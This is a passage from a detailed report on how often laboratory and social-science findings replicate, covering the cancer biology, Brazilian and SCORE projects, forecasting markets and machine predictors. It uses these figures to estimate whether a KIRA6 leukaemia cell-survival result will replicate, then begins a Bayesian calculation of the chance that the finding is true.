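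*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The authors had stated that they preregistered the paper's analyses, but they had not preregistered those behind its main claim. The editors also objected that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had misstated what the study was originally designed to test. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories working in the ordinary way, so even a valid 86 per cent replication rate could not have shown that the careful methods were responsible.

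Large samples and advance registration are still sensible because they address known causes of false positives. But this paper gives a laboratory that uses them no basis for assuming that 86 per cent of its own results will replicate. SCORE cannot provide an expected rate either, because its papers date from 2009 to 2018, mostly before journals tightened their rules on sharing data and code. Replication rates may have improved since.

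### From surveys to cell cultures

For someone with one positive laboratory assay, the most useful lesson from these projects is the effect of selection, which is not limited to studies of people. KIRA6 stood out among three compounds because of its result in one of four leukaemia lines, and the largest of a dozen noisy readings is more likely to have been inflated by chance than one chosen at random. A second laboratory should therefore expect, on average, a smaller gap between the leukaemia cells and the control cells than the 18-fold gap the first laboratory reported.

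The social science figures cannot be used to predict how much smaller a drug's effect on cells will be when the experiment is repeated. An r of 0.25 or a difference of 0.6 standard deviations measures an effect relative to the variation between people. Cells of one line are nearly genetically identical and live in controlled conditions, so a drug's effect can be many times larger than the variation between wells. The concentration that halves viability is not measured relative to variation, so the halving of effects in psychology is no reason to adjust 10 nM to 20 nM. It still makes sense to plan the second experiment for a smaller effect than the first one showed.

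These replication rates are a poor guide to laboratory biology, and could be too high or too low. Laboratory findings should be easier to repeat because experimental units vary less. But a typical SCORE study had a couple of hundred observations, while a cell experiment may have three independent runs. Cell lines can also be mislabelled and batches of reagent can go bad, problems with no equivalent in a questionnaire. Neither the 2015 psychology project nor SCORE included an experiment that measured how many cells survived exposure to a compound, and both missed the parts of their own fields most like laboratory biology. In the psychology project, eligible studies that no team took on often required macaques, brain scanners or other specialised resources. SCORE admitted only studies of human data, from individuals up to whole firms and governments.

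## How often findings in cancer biology and wider biomedicine replicate

Replication projects in laboratory biology are fewer and smaller than those in the social sciences, but they offer the closest comparison for a new laboratory result because they cover experiments on cultured cells, including some tests that work on the same principle as the KIRA6 assay. Their success rates range from about 10% to more than 50%, probably in large part because the projects chose different experiments and repeated them in different ways.

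### What drug companies reported

Scientists at the drug companies Bayer and Amgen tried to repeat published studies, in cancer biology and related fields, that could have led to new therapies. Prinz and colleagues reported in 2011 that 25 per cent of the attempts at Bayer had succeeded, and Begley and Ellis reported in 2012 that 11 per cent had at Amgen.

Both companies withheld most of the details for commercial reasons. According to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, they released very little about which studies failed, how their scientists had tried to repeat them, or what obstacles they met. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how many failures came from a false original finding and how many from a missing reagent or an altered protocol. A company looking for a drug might also count a real but weak effect as a failure. The two figures justify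 repeating an academic result before investing in it, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often the repeat will succeed.

Two efforts in neurology gave similarly discouraging results. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. None worked, although earlier research in the model had reported benefits. A programme that repeated 12 studies of spinal cord injury in animals clearly replicated only two, one under restricted conditions and the other with a much weaker effect.

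Surveys are sometimes quoted alongside these figures, but they measure how many researchers have ever failed to replicate a result. In a 2016 survey, 60 per cent of the biologists who responded had failed to replicate one of their own results, and more than 75 per cent had failed to replicate another laboratory's. A biologist who had repeated a hundred of their own experiments and failed once would be counted in that 60 per cent, so the survey doesn't measure how often results replicate.

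### Why the cancer project finished only 50 of its 193 experiments

Unlike the companies, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology published its plans, data and results. The team chose 193 experiments, had plans accepted for 87 of them, and completed 50, from 23 papers. Errington and colleagues describe obstacles at every stage.

To decide how many mice or cell cultures to use, the team needed the size of each original effect and the spread around it. Only four of the 193 experiments had any of these data publicly available. The team asked the original authors for the rest but received nothing for 131 experiments (68 per cent).

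The published methods were also too incomplete for the team to write a protocol for any of the 193 experiments without asking the original authors questions. In a mild case, the paper left out catalogue numbers and the density of the cells. In a severe one, it did not say how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse or on which days they took measurements. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they either gave no help or did not reply. For 136 experiments, the team also needed cell lines, antibodies or other materials that it could not buy or get from a repository, and the authors offered to share them for 94 of these.

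Experts had reviewed and accepted every protocol in advance, but 67 per cent needed changes once the experiments began, and the laboratories could make only 41 per cent of those changes.

The unfinished experiments are the main weakness in using the project as a reference class. If the papers with the vaguest methods were also the least reliable, the missing experiments would have replicated less often than the 50 completed ones, and the project's rate is too high. If the missing experiments were sound but technically demanding, the rate may be too low. The project's team says it does not know whether the barriers made success more or less likely.

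A laboratory with a new result can avoid most of these obstacles because it still has its notebooks, its frozen cells and perhaps the same batches of reagent. Recording the catalogue numbers, cell densities and timings at this stage takes little effort, and a second laboratory will need them.

### What the 50 experiments found

Many experiments measured more than one outcome, such as tumour size and how long the animal survived, so the 50 experiments gave 158 effects to compare. The original researchers had interpreted 136 of these as positive and 22 as null (no meaningful effect).

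Ninety-seven of the positive effects had numerical results that could be tested for significance. The replications found a significant effect in the same direction for 42 of them (43 per cent), no significant effect for 48, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for seven. If the original results had all been accurate, about 87 per cent of the replications should have succeeded, given their statistical power. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the observed rate, 25 to 62 per cent, is wide for a sample of 97 because the effects come from only 23 papers. Effects from one paper share cells, reagents and researchers, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

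For 79 per cent of the 136 positive effects, the replication went in the same direction as the original. This is an easier test, since noise alone would pass it half the time. We would expect roughly this result if 58 per cent of the effects were real and the rest were noise.

Some of the failed replications may have narrowly missed real effects, in which case many of their p-values should lie just above 0.05. The project team checked the 59 results that were not significant, including those for original null effects, and found that their p-values were spread about as evenly as they would be if no effects existed. The check cannot rule out small effects, however, because in small samples these produce p-values spread almost as evenly as no effect would. The median replication of a positive effect had a sample size of 12. Even if that means 12 units in each group, the usual approximation gives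 only about 18 per cent power to detect the median effect that the replications found.

Effects shrank more than in any of the social science projects. The median effect fell 85 per cent, from 2.96 standard deviations in the original experiments to 0.43 in the replications. Among positive effects reported as numbers, 94 of 97 were smaller in the replication; about half would have been if the original estimates had been accurate. A follow-up designed to detect an effect of 0.43 standard deviations needs about 47 times as many experimental units as one designed to detect 2.96.

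An effect measured in standard deviations can shrink because the gap between the groups is smaller or because the spread within each group is larger. If the original laboratory counted wells as independent experiments, it would have reported too little spread, and its effect would look very large even if the gap between treated and control cells was accurate. The cancer biology figures combine the two causes, but the Brazilian project described below measured them separately.

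Null results replicated more often than positive ones. Under the project's summary rule, which requires a pass on at least three of five criteria, 80 per cent of the null effects replicated (12 of 15), compared with 40 per cent of the positive ones (39 of 97). The comparison favours null results, because a small, noisy experiment can easily give a null result twice even when there is a real effect. Four of the 15 null effects became significant in the replication. Missed effects matter most for safety, since a test that finds no toxicity may have been too small to detect it. Similarly, the two compounds that had little effect in the Co-Scientist experiments might still have a modest one.

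### Cells and animals

Animal experiments replicated far less often than experiments without animals. Among the positive effects, about 3 of 25 animal replications (12 per cent) were significant in the same direction, compared with about 39 of 72 replications without animals (54 per cent).

The gap mostly reflects smaller original effects in animals (a median of 1.61 standard deviations, against 3.65 for the other experiments). Effects shrank by similar proportions in both groups, 84 per cent in animals and 78 per cent elsewhere, but a smaller original effect is more likely to fall below the significance threshold. The original animal experiments also reported few safeguards. None of the 15 reported blinding, which keeps the people handling or measuring the animals from knowing which were treated, and only one reported randomly assigning animals to groups.

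The cancer project's closest figure for someone with a positive cell assay is 54 per cent. This is almost the same as SCORE's 55 per cent of claims in the social sciences, though the two rates come from very different experiments. The cancer figure covers many kinds of test on cells, not only survival, and the original papers were among the most cited in the field. The project's team points out that selecting highly cited papers could bias the rate in either direction. Surprising findings may attract more citations and be less likely to be true, while findings in prestigious journals may have passed closer scrutiny before publication.

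### A random sample from Brazil

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative avoided that problem by choosing experiments for their method instead of their fame. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in a reviewed preprint of July 2026. The coordinators searched for papers from 1998 to 2017 with mainly Brazilian authors that used one of three common methods:

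- the MTT assay, a cell-survival test that relies on the same kind of colour change as the KIRA6 test;
- RT-PCR, which measures how much RNA a gene produces;
- the elevated plus maze, which measures anxiety in rodents by how willing they are to enter the open arms of a raised maze.

The researchers took the first statistically significant comparison between two groups from each paper. They excluded experiments that would cost more than about US$1,300 to replicate or that needed materials that could not be bought. The remaining experiments were relatively cheap and simple, so they should be easier to repeat than most.

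Three laboratories were to repeat each of 60 experiments, 20 for each method. The coordinators copied the methods from each paper into a protocol and left gaps where the paper lacked detail. Each laboratory filled the gaps without knowing which paper the experiment came from or the original result. Reviewers checked the protocols before the coordinators registered them. The coordinators chose sample sizes that would give each laboratory 95 per cent power to detect the original effect, measured in standard deviations.

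Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that had not seen the results then decided which replications were valid. It rejected 53, most often because the laboratory had departed too far from the protocol, but in 12 cases solely because the laboratory had used the wrong experimental unit. For cell lines, each unit was supposed to be a separate passage, a fresh culture grown from the previous one, but many laboratories counted something else, so pseudoreplication occurred even where the protocol had defined the unit.

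The main analysis covers the remaining 90 replications of 45 experiments. Only nine of these experiments had three valid replications, while 27 had two and nine had one.

### Twenty to 44 per cent

Amaral and colleagues applied five criteria to the 45 experiments, and the replication rate ranged from 20 to 44 per cent. For nine experiments (20 per cent), the pooled result of the replications, without the original, was significant in the same direction as the original. For ten (22 per cent), at least half the individual replications were significant. The pooled replication fell inside the original's confidence interval for 29 per cent. For 42 per cent, at least half the laboratories judged that they had replicated the result, though many of them counted any effect in the right direction. The original estimate lay inside a prediction interval built from the replications for 44 per cent of the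 39 experiments with more than one replication.

The project's main statistical weakness is that many replications had less power than planned, because their measurements varied much more than the original papers had led the laboratories to expect. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was typically 82 per cent higher in the replications, and the gap was nearly fourfold for RT-PCR. The replicating laboratories may have had less control over their experiments, or the original papers may have understated the variation, for example by dropping outliers or counting wells as independent experiments. Amaral and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right.

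Low power reduces the significance rate but raises the prediction-interval rate, because imprecise replications produce wide intervals. When Amaral and colleagues counted only the 35 experiments whose combined replications had at least 80 per cent power, the significance rate rose to 26 per cent and the prediction-interval rate fell to 38 per cent. Low power therefore explains only a small part of the failures.

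They also ran the analysis with every combination of criterion, set of experiments and statistical method that they considered reasonable. The replication rates ranged from 0 to 78 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent and half of them between 19 and 33 per cent.

The effects also shrank. The means of the two groups differed by 80 per cent in the median original experiment and by 8 per cent in the median replication. Pseudoreplication in the original papers cannot explain the fall, because a difference between means doesn't depend on the spread within each group. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project chose only significant results, but a fall of nine-tenths suggests that the original effects were more than mildly exaggerated.

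### The cell-survival assay

The MTT results, which are the closest match to the KIRA6 experiment, were better than those for the other methods. Amaral and colleagues expressed each effect as a ratio between the two group means, then divided the original ratio by the replication's, so a value of 1 would mean the effect did not shrink. The median was 1.51 for MTT, 1.75 for RT-PCR and 2.01 for the maze.

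Suppose a paper reports that a compound halves the colour signal, so the control wells read twice as high as the treated ones. Dividing that ratio of 2 by 1.51 gives about 1.32, so the treated wells would keep about three-quarters of the control signal, and the reduction would be about a quarter instead of a half. This calculation applies to a difference at one dose. It doesn't show how much a halving concentration, such as KIRA6's 10 nM, would change.

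Variation was less of a problem for MTT than for RT-PCR. The original coefficients of variation were 85 per cent as large as those in the replications, a difference that chance could explain. Variation therefore does not easily explain the failures. Outside RT-PCR, the replications usually had adequate power, and those that did not reach significance tended to find effects near zero. Amaral and colleagues take this as a sign that the original results were false positives or did not extend beyond the conditions of the original experiment.

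Raw light readings from cell-survival tests are not comparable between days, so they paired each treated culture with the control culture from the same day. Without this pairing, the variation rose markedly and fewer results were significant. A laboratory that repeats the test on several days should include a control every day and analyse the results in pairs.

### Do the laboratories agree with each other?

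When a replication and an original disagree, either result could be the outlier. Most projects cannot tell which because they run only one replication per finding. The Brazilian project was able to compare how much each replication differed from the original with how much replications of the same experiment differed from each other.

Across all three methods, the original result differed from the replications more than the replications differed from one another, typically by a factor of 1.21 (p = 0.01). This suggests that some of the failures come from selective reporting, small samples or a preference for positive results in the original papers. The replicating laboratories did not know the original result and had no obvious reason to prefer a particular one.

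The method made a large difference:

| Method | Gap from original, relative to gap between replications | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated plus maze | 1.55 | 0.007 |
| RT-PCR | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| MTT | 1.12 | 0.64 |

For MTT, the laboratories disagreed with each other almost as much as they disagreed with the original paper. With no more than 20 MTT experiments, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, so it doesn't establish that the original papers were right. But it shows that a cell-survival result can change considerably from one competent laboratory to the next. Three runs in a single laboratory show how much the result varies between days but not between laboratories, so the confidence interval around that laboratory's result is too narrow as a guide to what another laboratory will find.

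### Errors in the replications

The project's coordinators first posted their results in April 2025. eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, an interview with the team, gives the range at that time as 15 to 45 per cent. When the coordinators later discussed each experiment with the laboratories, they found errors in how they had compiled the data that their earlier checks had missed. They revised the data for 26 replications, 18 per cent of the total. The corrected range, 20 to 44 per cent, is little different.

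In one MTT protocol, the coordinators had accidentally changed a treatment concentration from millimolar to micromolar, a thousandfold error. Two of the three laboratories noticed and corrected it. The third did not, and the committee rejected its replication. If only one laboratory had attempted the replication and had missed the error, the original finding might have appeared not to replicate.

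Laboratories departed from their registered protocols in 95 per cent of all replications and 88 per cent of those using the MTT assay. Most departures arose from the experiment itself, such as when cells would not grow under the published conditions. Others involved late deliveries, equipment or closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Amaral and colleagues call their project a "one-shot" replication, in which a laboratory defines the protocol in advance and then runs the experiment with little chance to adjust it. They contrast this with "best-shot" attempts, in which a laboratory keeps adjusting the protocol until the method works, as academic laboratories usually do when they repeat one another's experiments. One-shot projects probably underestimate how often a finding would replicate if a laboratory kept adjusting the protocol. The cancer biology project has the same limitation because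 it also fixed its protocols in advance. Best-shot attempts can overestimate replication, because a laboratory that stops adjusting when it gets the expected answer may be fitting the protocol to the result.

Another reason not to treat the Brazilian rate as a measure of whole papers' reliability is that the project repeated the first significant comparison in each paper, which often came from a preliminary experiment or a low dose. A failure to replicate that comparison need not undermine the paper's main conclusion.

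### A higher rate for fruit-fly immunity

A 2026 study of research on fruit fly immunity used a different method and reached a much more favourable result. Lemaitre and colleagues checked whether earlier or later publications had confirmed or contradicted the claims in 400 articles published between 1959 and 2011. Other publications had verified 61 per cent of the claims, partially verified 7.5 per cent and challenged only 6.8 per cent. Leaving out the remaining claims, about a quarter of the total, raises the verified share to 81 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on how we count unsettled claims.

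The study judged claims, whereas the cancer and Brazilian projects judged individual experiments. Another laboratory can confirm a claim by a different method, even when the original experiment does not replicate. For example, if a different IRE1α blocker killed stem-like leukaemia cells, that would support the idea behind KIRA6, even if nobody could reproduce the KIRA6 curve.

The evidence also came from the published literature, where a laboratory that fails to repeat a finding may never report the failure, but one that succeeds and builds on it probably will publish. The 6.8 per cent of claims that were challenged therefore probably understates the share that are wrong. Researchers in this field also had between one and several decades to confirm each claim, while a replication project usually tries to repeat a finding only once.

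The fly researchers also tested some previously untested claims in new experiments, which Westlake and colleagues describe in a companion article. But they concentrated on claims that looked suspicious or were easy to test, so the results don't give a rate for the field either. The 61 per cent is a reasonable guide to what eventually happens to claims in an active research area, but a poor one to whether the next laboratory will get the same result from the same assay.

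### Choosing a starting rate for a cell assay

For a go or no-go decision, the relevant figure is the share of replications that were significant in the same direction as the original. That share was 54 per cent for the cancer project's experiments without animals and 26 per cent for the Brazilian project's experiments with adequate power. (Amaral and colleagues quote the cancer project's overall rate as 39 per cent, but its own count of 42 out of 97 is 43 per cent.) Sampling error accounts for some of the gap. The Brazilian figure is based on nine successes in 35 experiments, which is compatible with a true rate of about 14 to 42 per cent, and the interval for the cancer project's overall rate is wider.

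The projects also differed in ways that could have affected their replication rates. The cancer team repeated key experiments from highly cited papers, asked the original authors for advice and materials, and used contract laboratories and specialist research facilities. The Brazilian team took the first significant result from ordinary papers, supplied academic laboratories with materials, and developed its protocols without information from the original authors. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say which raised or lowered the rate.

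A sensible starting estimate is therefore that a single positive cell assay has between a one in four and a one in two chance of replicating. The higher figure suits an experiment that supports a paper's main claim and that another laboratory will repeat with the original cells and the original team's help. The lower figure suits an early result that an unconnected laboratory will try to repeat from the published description alone. The KIRA6 result supports a main claim in a prominent paper, which favours the higher figure, but it depends on a single cell line.

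| Project | Sample | Criterion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer, 2011 | Promising published studies | Company's own, details unpublished | 25% |
| Amgen, 2012 | Promising published studies | Company's own, details unpublished | 11% |
| Spinal cord injury | 12 replications | Clear replication | 17% |
| Cancer biology | 136 positive effects | Same direction | 79% |
| Cancer biology | 97 positive effects | Significant in same direction | 43% |
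| Cancer biology, without animals | About 72 positive effects | Significant in same direction | 54% |
| Cancer biology, animals | About 25 positive effects | Significant in same direction | 12% |
| Cancer biology | 97 positive effects | At least three of five criteria | 40% |
| Cancer biology | 15 null effects | At least three of five criteria | 80% |
| Brazil | 45 experiments | Pooled replications significant in same direction | 20% |
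| Brazil, adequate power | 35 experiments | Pooled replications significant in same direction | 26% |
| Brazil | 90 single replications | Significant in same direction | 19% |
| Brazil | 39 experiments | Original inside replications' prediction interval | 44% |
| Fruit-fly immunity | Claims from 400 articles | Verified by other publications | 61% |

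## Adjusting the average rate to a particular experiment

The starting estimate for a positive cell assay, between one in four and one in two, averages over strong and weak results and over careful and careless laboratories. Several projects have looked for features that distinguish findings that replicate from those that don't. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and economics, so it supports only modest adjustments to the estimate for a cell assay.

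The adjustments are easiest to make in odds, the number of successes expected for each failure. A 50 per cent chance is odds of 1, and a 25 per cent chance is odds of 0.33. If findings with some feature have twice the odds of the average finding, we can double the odds for a new finding that has that feature.

### The strength of the original result

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled 103 findings from four replication projects in psychology, economics and social science, of which 49 per cent had replicated. About 74 per cent of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or below replicated, compared with 28 per cent of those with a larger p-value. A p-value of 0.005 or below therefore multiplies the average odds of replication by about 3, and a larger one multiplies them by about 0.4. No other feature of the original studies has such a large and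 simple effect in these data.

The support from laboratory biology is weaker. In the cancer biology project, experiments with larger original effects tended to have larger replication effects, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 means the original and replication effects rank in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated). In the Brazilian project, the correlation was 0.35. The Brazilian team also tested whether the original p-value and the original effect in standard deviations predicted success, and neither was among the predictors that stood out. The project had only 45 experiments and few successes, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

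*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* concludes that animal experiments replicated less often mainly because their original effects were smaller, so the original effect size is a more useful predictor of replication than whether the experiment used animals. Anyone who has already raised their estimate for a large original effect should therefore not raise it again because the experiment used cells.

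A large observed effect is also weaker evidence when the experiment is small. With three experimental units in each group, an ordinary t-test reaches p = 0.05 only if the observed difference is at least 2.3 standard deviations. Every significant result from such an experiment therefore looks large, whatever the true effect, and a difference of 2.5 standard deviations is no reason to raise the estimate. To reach p = 0.005, the difference must be about 4.6 standard deviations.

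### How much the measurements varied

The Brazilian results are a reason for caution about very tight error bars. In 33 of the 45 experiments, the original paper reported less variation relative to the mean than the replications found. If the replications were closer to the truth, a laboratory that used the original paper's spread to plan a second experiment with 95 per cent power would have less power than it intended. With the typical understatement in that project, the real power would be about 50 per cent by the usual normal approximation. It would be about 86 per cent for the MTT cell-survival assay, where the understatement was small, and about 17 per cent for RT-PCR.

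Low variation does not by itself show that a finding is false, however. Within the Brazilian sample, effects shrank more when the original experiment had high variation (rank correlation 0.41). Selecting significant results would produce this pattern, because a noisy experiment reaches significance only when it overestimates the effect. If the spread is unusually small for the assay, there is reason to ask what the laboratory counted as a unit and whether it dropped any outliers. When the spread is large and the p-value is just under 0.05, readers should expect a smaller effect in a replication.

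### Features that predicted little

The cancer biology team tested five possible influences on replication: whether the experiment used animals, whether a contract laboratory ran the repeat, whether a university core facility did, whether the original team shared materials, and how well the original team answered questions about its methods. None had a consistent, significant association with success. This weakens the original team's help as a reason for preferring the upper end of the starting range. However, some of the five were strongly correlated, and 50 experiments were too few to separate their effects well.

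Of 22 positive effects that the original papers showed only as a representative image, with no numbers, 14 (64 per cent) were significant in the same direction in the replication, compared with 43 per cent of effects reported with numbers. There are too few cases to conclude that image-only effects replicate better, but they give no reason to lower the estimated replication rate for such effects.

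In Brazil, neither the journal's impact factor nor the university's ranking predicted replication. But the sample came mostly from low-impact journals, so it could not show much about prestigious ones, and journal and university rankings were informative in the retrospective study of fruit-fly immunity. In the Brazilian sample, experiments whose senior author had published a great deal in the previous five years gave somewhat weaker replications (rank correlation −0.31, p = 0.04). In the maze experiments, greater use of safeguards such as blinding was associated with more shrinkage, the opposite of what one would expect. Neither correlation is a good reason to adjust an estimate, because the team tested so many features that a few such correlations would turn up by chance, and the maze result rests on only 14 experiments.

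Confirming the original calculations also does little to raise the chance that a finding will replicate with new data, because SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, as Abatayo and colleagues report in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*.

### What other researchers expect

Before the Brazilian experiments began, 70 researchers each read summaries of 20 experiments and estimated the probability that each experiment would replicate. Their average forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the evidence in the replications, and of 0.44 with whether the effect was significant in the same direction. No feature of the original papers predicted the strength of the evidence as well. The researchers were too optimistic overall but better than chance at picking out the stronger findings. Effects also tended to shrink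 more in experiments they expected to be technically difficult.

Social scientists have tested forecasts more thoroughly, often with prediction markets. Researchers trade contracts that pay out only if a finding replicates, so the price is a collective estimate of the probability that it will. If a final price above 50 per cent counts as a prediction that the finding will replicate, the markets were right about 73 per cent of the findings in the pooled data that Gordon and colleagues analysed. The average price implied that 63 per cent would replicate, but only 49 per cent did.

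The markets were wrong more often when they predicted success. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, only three replicated, but about a third of those they expected to succeed failed. A prediction of failure cut the average odds of replication to about a ninth, while a prediction of success only doubled them. Part of this difference may come from the limited statistical power of some replications, which would have made some real effects appear not to replicate. Still, a well-informed colleague's doubt deserves more weight than their approval.

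Simple surveys predict replication almost as well as prediction markets. In the same data, the average survey answer had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcomes, against 0.58 for market prices, though the markets were significantly closer to the outcomes on average. A laboratory could therefore get most of the benefit by showing its methods and result to several specialists outside the project and asking each for the probability that the result will replicate.

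Later studies have confirmed the broad pattern, but with smaller correlations or few test cases. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on classic studies of social psychology and decision-making. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). They implied that 70 per cent of the studies would replicate, but 57 per cent did. This excess of 13 percentage points is close to the 14 points in the earlier pool, so it seems reasonable to lower an average forecast by about that much. The survey did worse than the markets, with a correlation of 0.26, which could be due to chance.

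SCORE used two methods to predict whether claims from 3,000 social science papers would replicate. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. Mody and colleagues report the results in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026). Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76, which means that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a 76 per cent chance of scoring higher than one that didn't, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The markets classified 73 per cent of claims correctly and the groups 68 per cent, but each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points because only 37 high-powered replications were available.

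Experience may matter less than one would think. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) compared how well beginners and more experienced participants predicted whether claims from COVID-19 preprints would replicate, using a structured process. Both groups did better than chance, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

### Machine forecasts

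Early results suggested that software could match these human forecasts. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four replication projects and reached 70 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 0.77. They tested the models by repeatedly holding back part of the same data, so these figures do not show how the models would do on a new project.

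SCORE funded three automated systems, whose methods included markets of software agents. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems roughly reproduced the spread of human judgements but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The systems had learned to predict what experts thought, and only a limited number of actual replications were available.

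A public competition followed in 2025. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, and lower is better. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives the scores for all three rounds:

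| Round | Claims scored | Teams beating 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | about 4 points higher than bottom | |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The 45-point gap in the second round is about as large as the 46-point gap that Gordon and colleagues found between findings with small and larger p-values. It narrowed to 32 points in the third round, when the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. The probabilities themselves were less reliable. Claims given the highest probabilities replicated much less often than predicted, perhaps because the teams had learned from earlier rounds in which 52 and 55 per cent of claims replicated, while only 46 per cent did in the third. The figures also overstate the models' performance, because they count only whichever of each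 team's entries turned out to score best.

Combining people and software may help. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti 2026), markets with both human and artificial traders matched or beat purely artificial ones in most cases. None of these systems has a published record on cell assays, so a machine forecast for a result like KIRA6 should not replace the starting rate, though it might help researchers decide which of several findings to repeat first.

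### What belongs to the laboratory

Some of the uncertainty comes from the laboratory where the experiment was done and can't be seen in any feature of the published result. In 1999, Crabbe and colleagues reported testing the same strains of mice on six behaviours in three laboratories at the same time, with matched equipment and protocols. The laboratories still got systematically different results, and for some tests the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory.

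Niepel and colleagues did something similar for drugs and cultured cells in 2019, across five research centres. The hardest causes of disagreement to find and control were those that depended on the biological context, because their influence changed with the drug and the cells' growth conditions. A laboratory that gets consistent results for one compound therefore can't assume that its results for another will be as reproducible elsewhere.

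Confusion over the experimental unit, which was common in the Brazilian project, is easier to fix. The coordinators sometimes struggled to establish what a laboratory had counted as a unit, because researchers have no standard words for it. Removing the 53 invalid replications barely changed the replication rate. The team attributes this to the faults having biased the results in both directions. Departures from the protocol tend to hide an effect, while units that are too alike can make a weak effect look significant.

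A calculation shows how strong the second influence can be. Suppose a compound does nothing, but small differences in the cells or the diluted drug shift the gap between treated and control wells from run to run, and these shifts have the same standard deviation as readings from single wells on one plate. A laboratory that runs one plate, with three treated and three control wells, and counts the wells as independent will get p below 0.05 about 15 per cent of the time instead of 5. With six wells of each kind, the rate rises to about 29 per cent, because more wells make that run's shift easier to detect but there is still only one run. The remedy is to average the wells within each run and compare the averages across runs.

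### A worked adjustment for KIRA6

Our example is the claim that KIRA6 affects KG-1a leukaemia cells more strongly than TK6 control cells. We want to estimate the chance that an independent laboratory, using the same assay and enough separate runs, will find a significant difference in the same direction.

The starting range is 25 to 50 per cent. The upper figure already comes from experiments without animals, but the lower one comes from a Brazilian rate that combines cell-survival tests with RT-PCR and maze tests. Effects in the cell-survival tests shrank least on replication, so the lower figure can rise to about 30 per cent, though the size of that increase is a judgement.

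The next adjustment depends on what "n = 3" means. If the laboratory ran the assay three separate times, the 18-fold gap is strong evidence. A t-test on the logarithms of the halving concentrations would give p below 0.005 as long as those concentrations typically varied by less than about 1.9-fold between runs. In the social science data, a p-value that low multiplies the odds by 3. The support from laboratory biology is weaker, so it is safer to give the multiplier half its weight by taking its square root, 1.7. If the three measurements were wells on one plate, there is no valid p-value, and it is better to use the weak-evidence multiplier, which is 0.64 at half weight. A harsher penalty would partly double-count the mistake of treating wells as separate runs, since many of the published experiments behind the starting rate probably made it too.

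The last adjustment is for picking KG-1a as the best of four leukaemia lines. No replication project has measured how much such a choice lowers the odds, so the 0.7 multiplier used here is a guess.

| Step | Multiplier on the odds | Three separate runs | Three wells on one plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting range for a cell assay | | 25–50% | 25–50% |
| Cell-survival method | lower end only | 30–50% | 30–50% |
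| Strength of the evidence | 1.7 or 0.64 | 43–63% | 22–39% |
| Best of four cell lines | 0.7 | 34–55% | 16–31% |
| Journal, institution | none | 34–55% | 16–31% |

The average rate needs no further reduction for differences between laboratories, because replication rates already come from comparing one laboratory's results with another's. Specialists' forecasts could replace the adjustment for strength of evidence but should not be added to it, since forecasters will already have looked at the effect size and p-value.

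The ranges are about 15 to 20 points wide, mostly because the starting range is wide. A reader who thinks the guess for the four cell lines is too severe can leave it out, which gives 43 to 63 per cent for separate runs. Whether the three measurements were separate runs makes a larger difference than any other step in the table, and the laboratory can check this in its notebook.

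## Turning a replication rate into a probability that the finding is true

Assuming three separate runs, the estimate of 34 to 55 per cent for KIRA6 is the chance that another laboratory would again find a significant difference. It is not the probability that KIRA6 really affects KG-1a cells more than control cells. A small repeat can miss a real effect, and chance can produce a significant difference twice in a row when there is no effect. A finding is usually more likely to be true than to replicate, and how much more likely depends on the power of the repeats.

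### Bayes' rule, counted out

Suppose laboratories test 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true, so each has a prior probability of 10 per cent. Every hypothesis gets one experiment with a power of 0.80. A result counts as positive only if it is significant in the predicted direction, which happens by chance for 2.5 per cent of false hypotheses. On average, 80 of the 100 true hypotheses test positive, along with 22.5 of the 900 false ones. A hypothesis that tests positive therefore has a posterior probability of 78 per cent (80 out of 102.5).

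To make this general, write π for the prior probability, w for the power and f for the false-positive rate. For each hypothesis tested, the experiments produce on average πw true positives and (1 − π)f false ones. Dividing the true positives by the false ones gives the odds that a positive result is true:

posterior odds = π/(1 − π) × w/f

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The prior odds are π/(1 − π), and w/f is the likelihood ratio, which shows how many times more often a true hypothesis passes the test than a false one. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.025 = 32, so the posterior odds are about 3.6 to 1, or 78 per cent. The share of positive results that are true, T, is

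T = πw / (πw + (1 − π)f)

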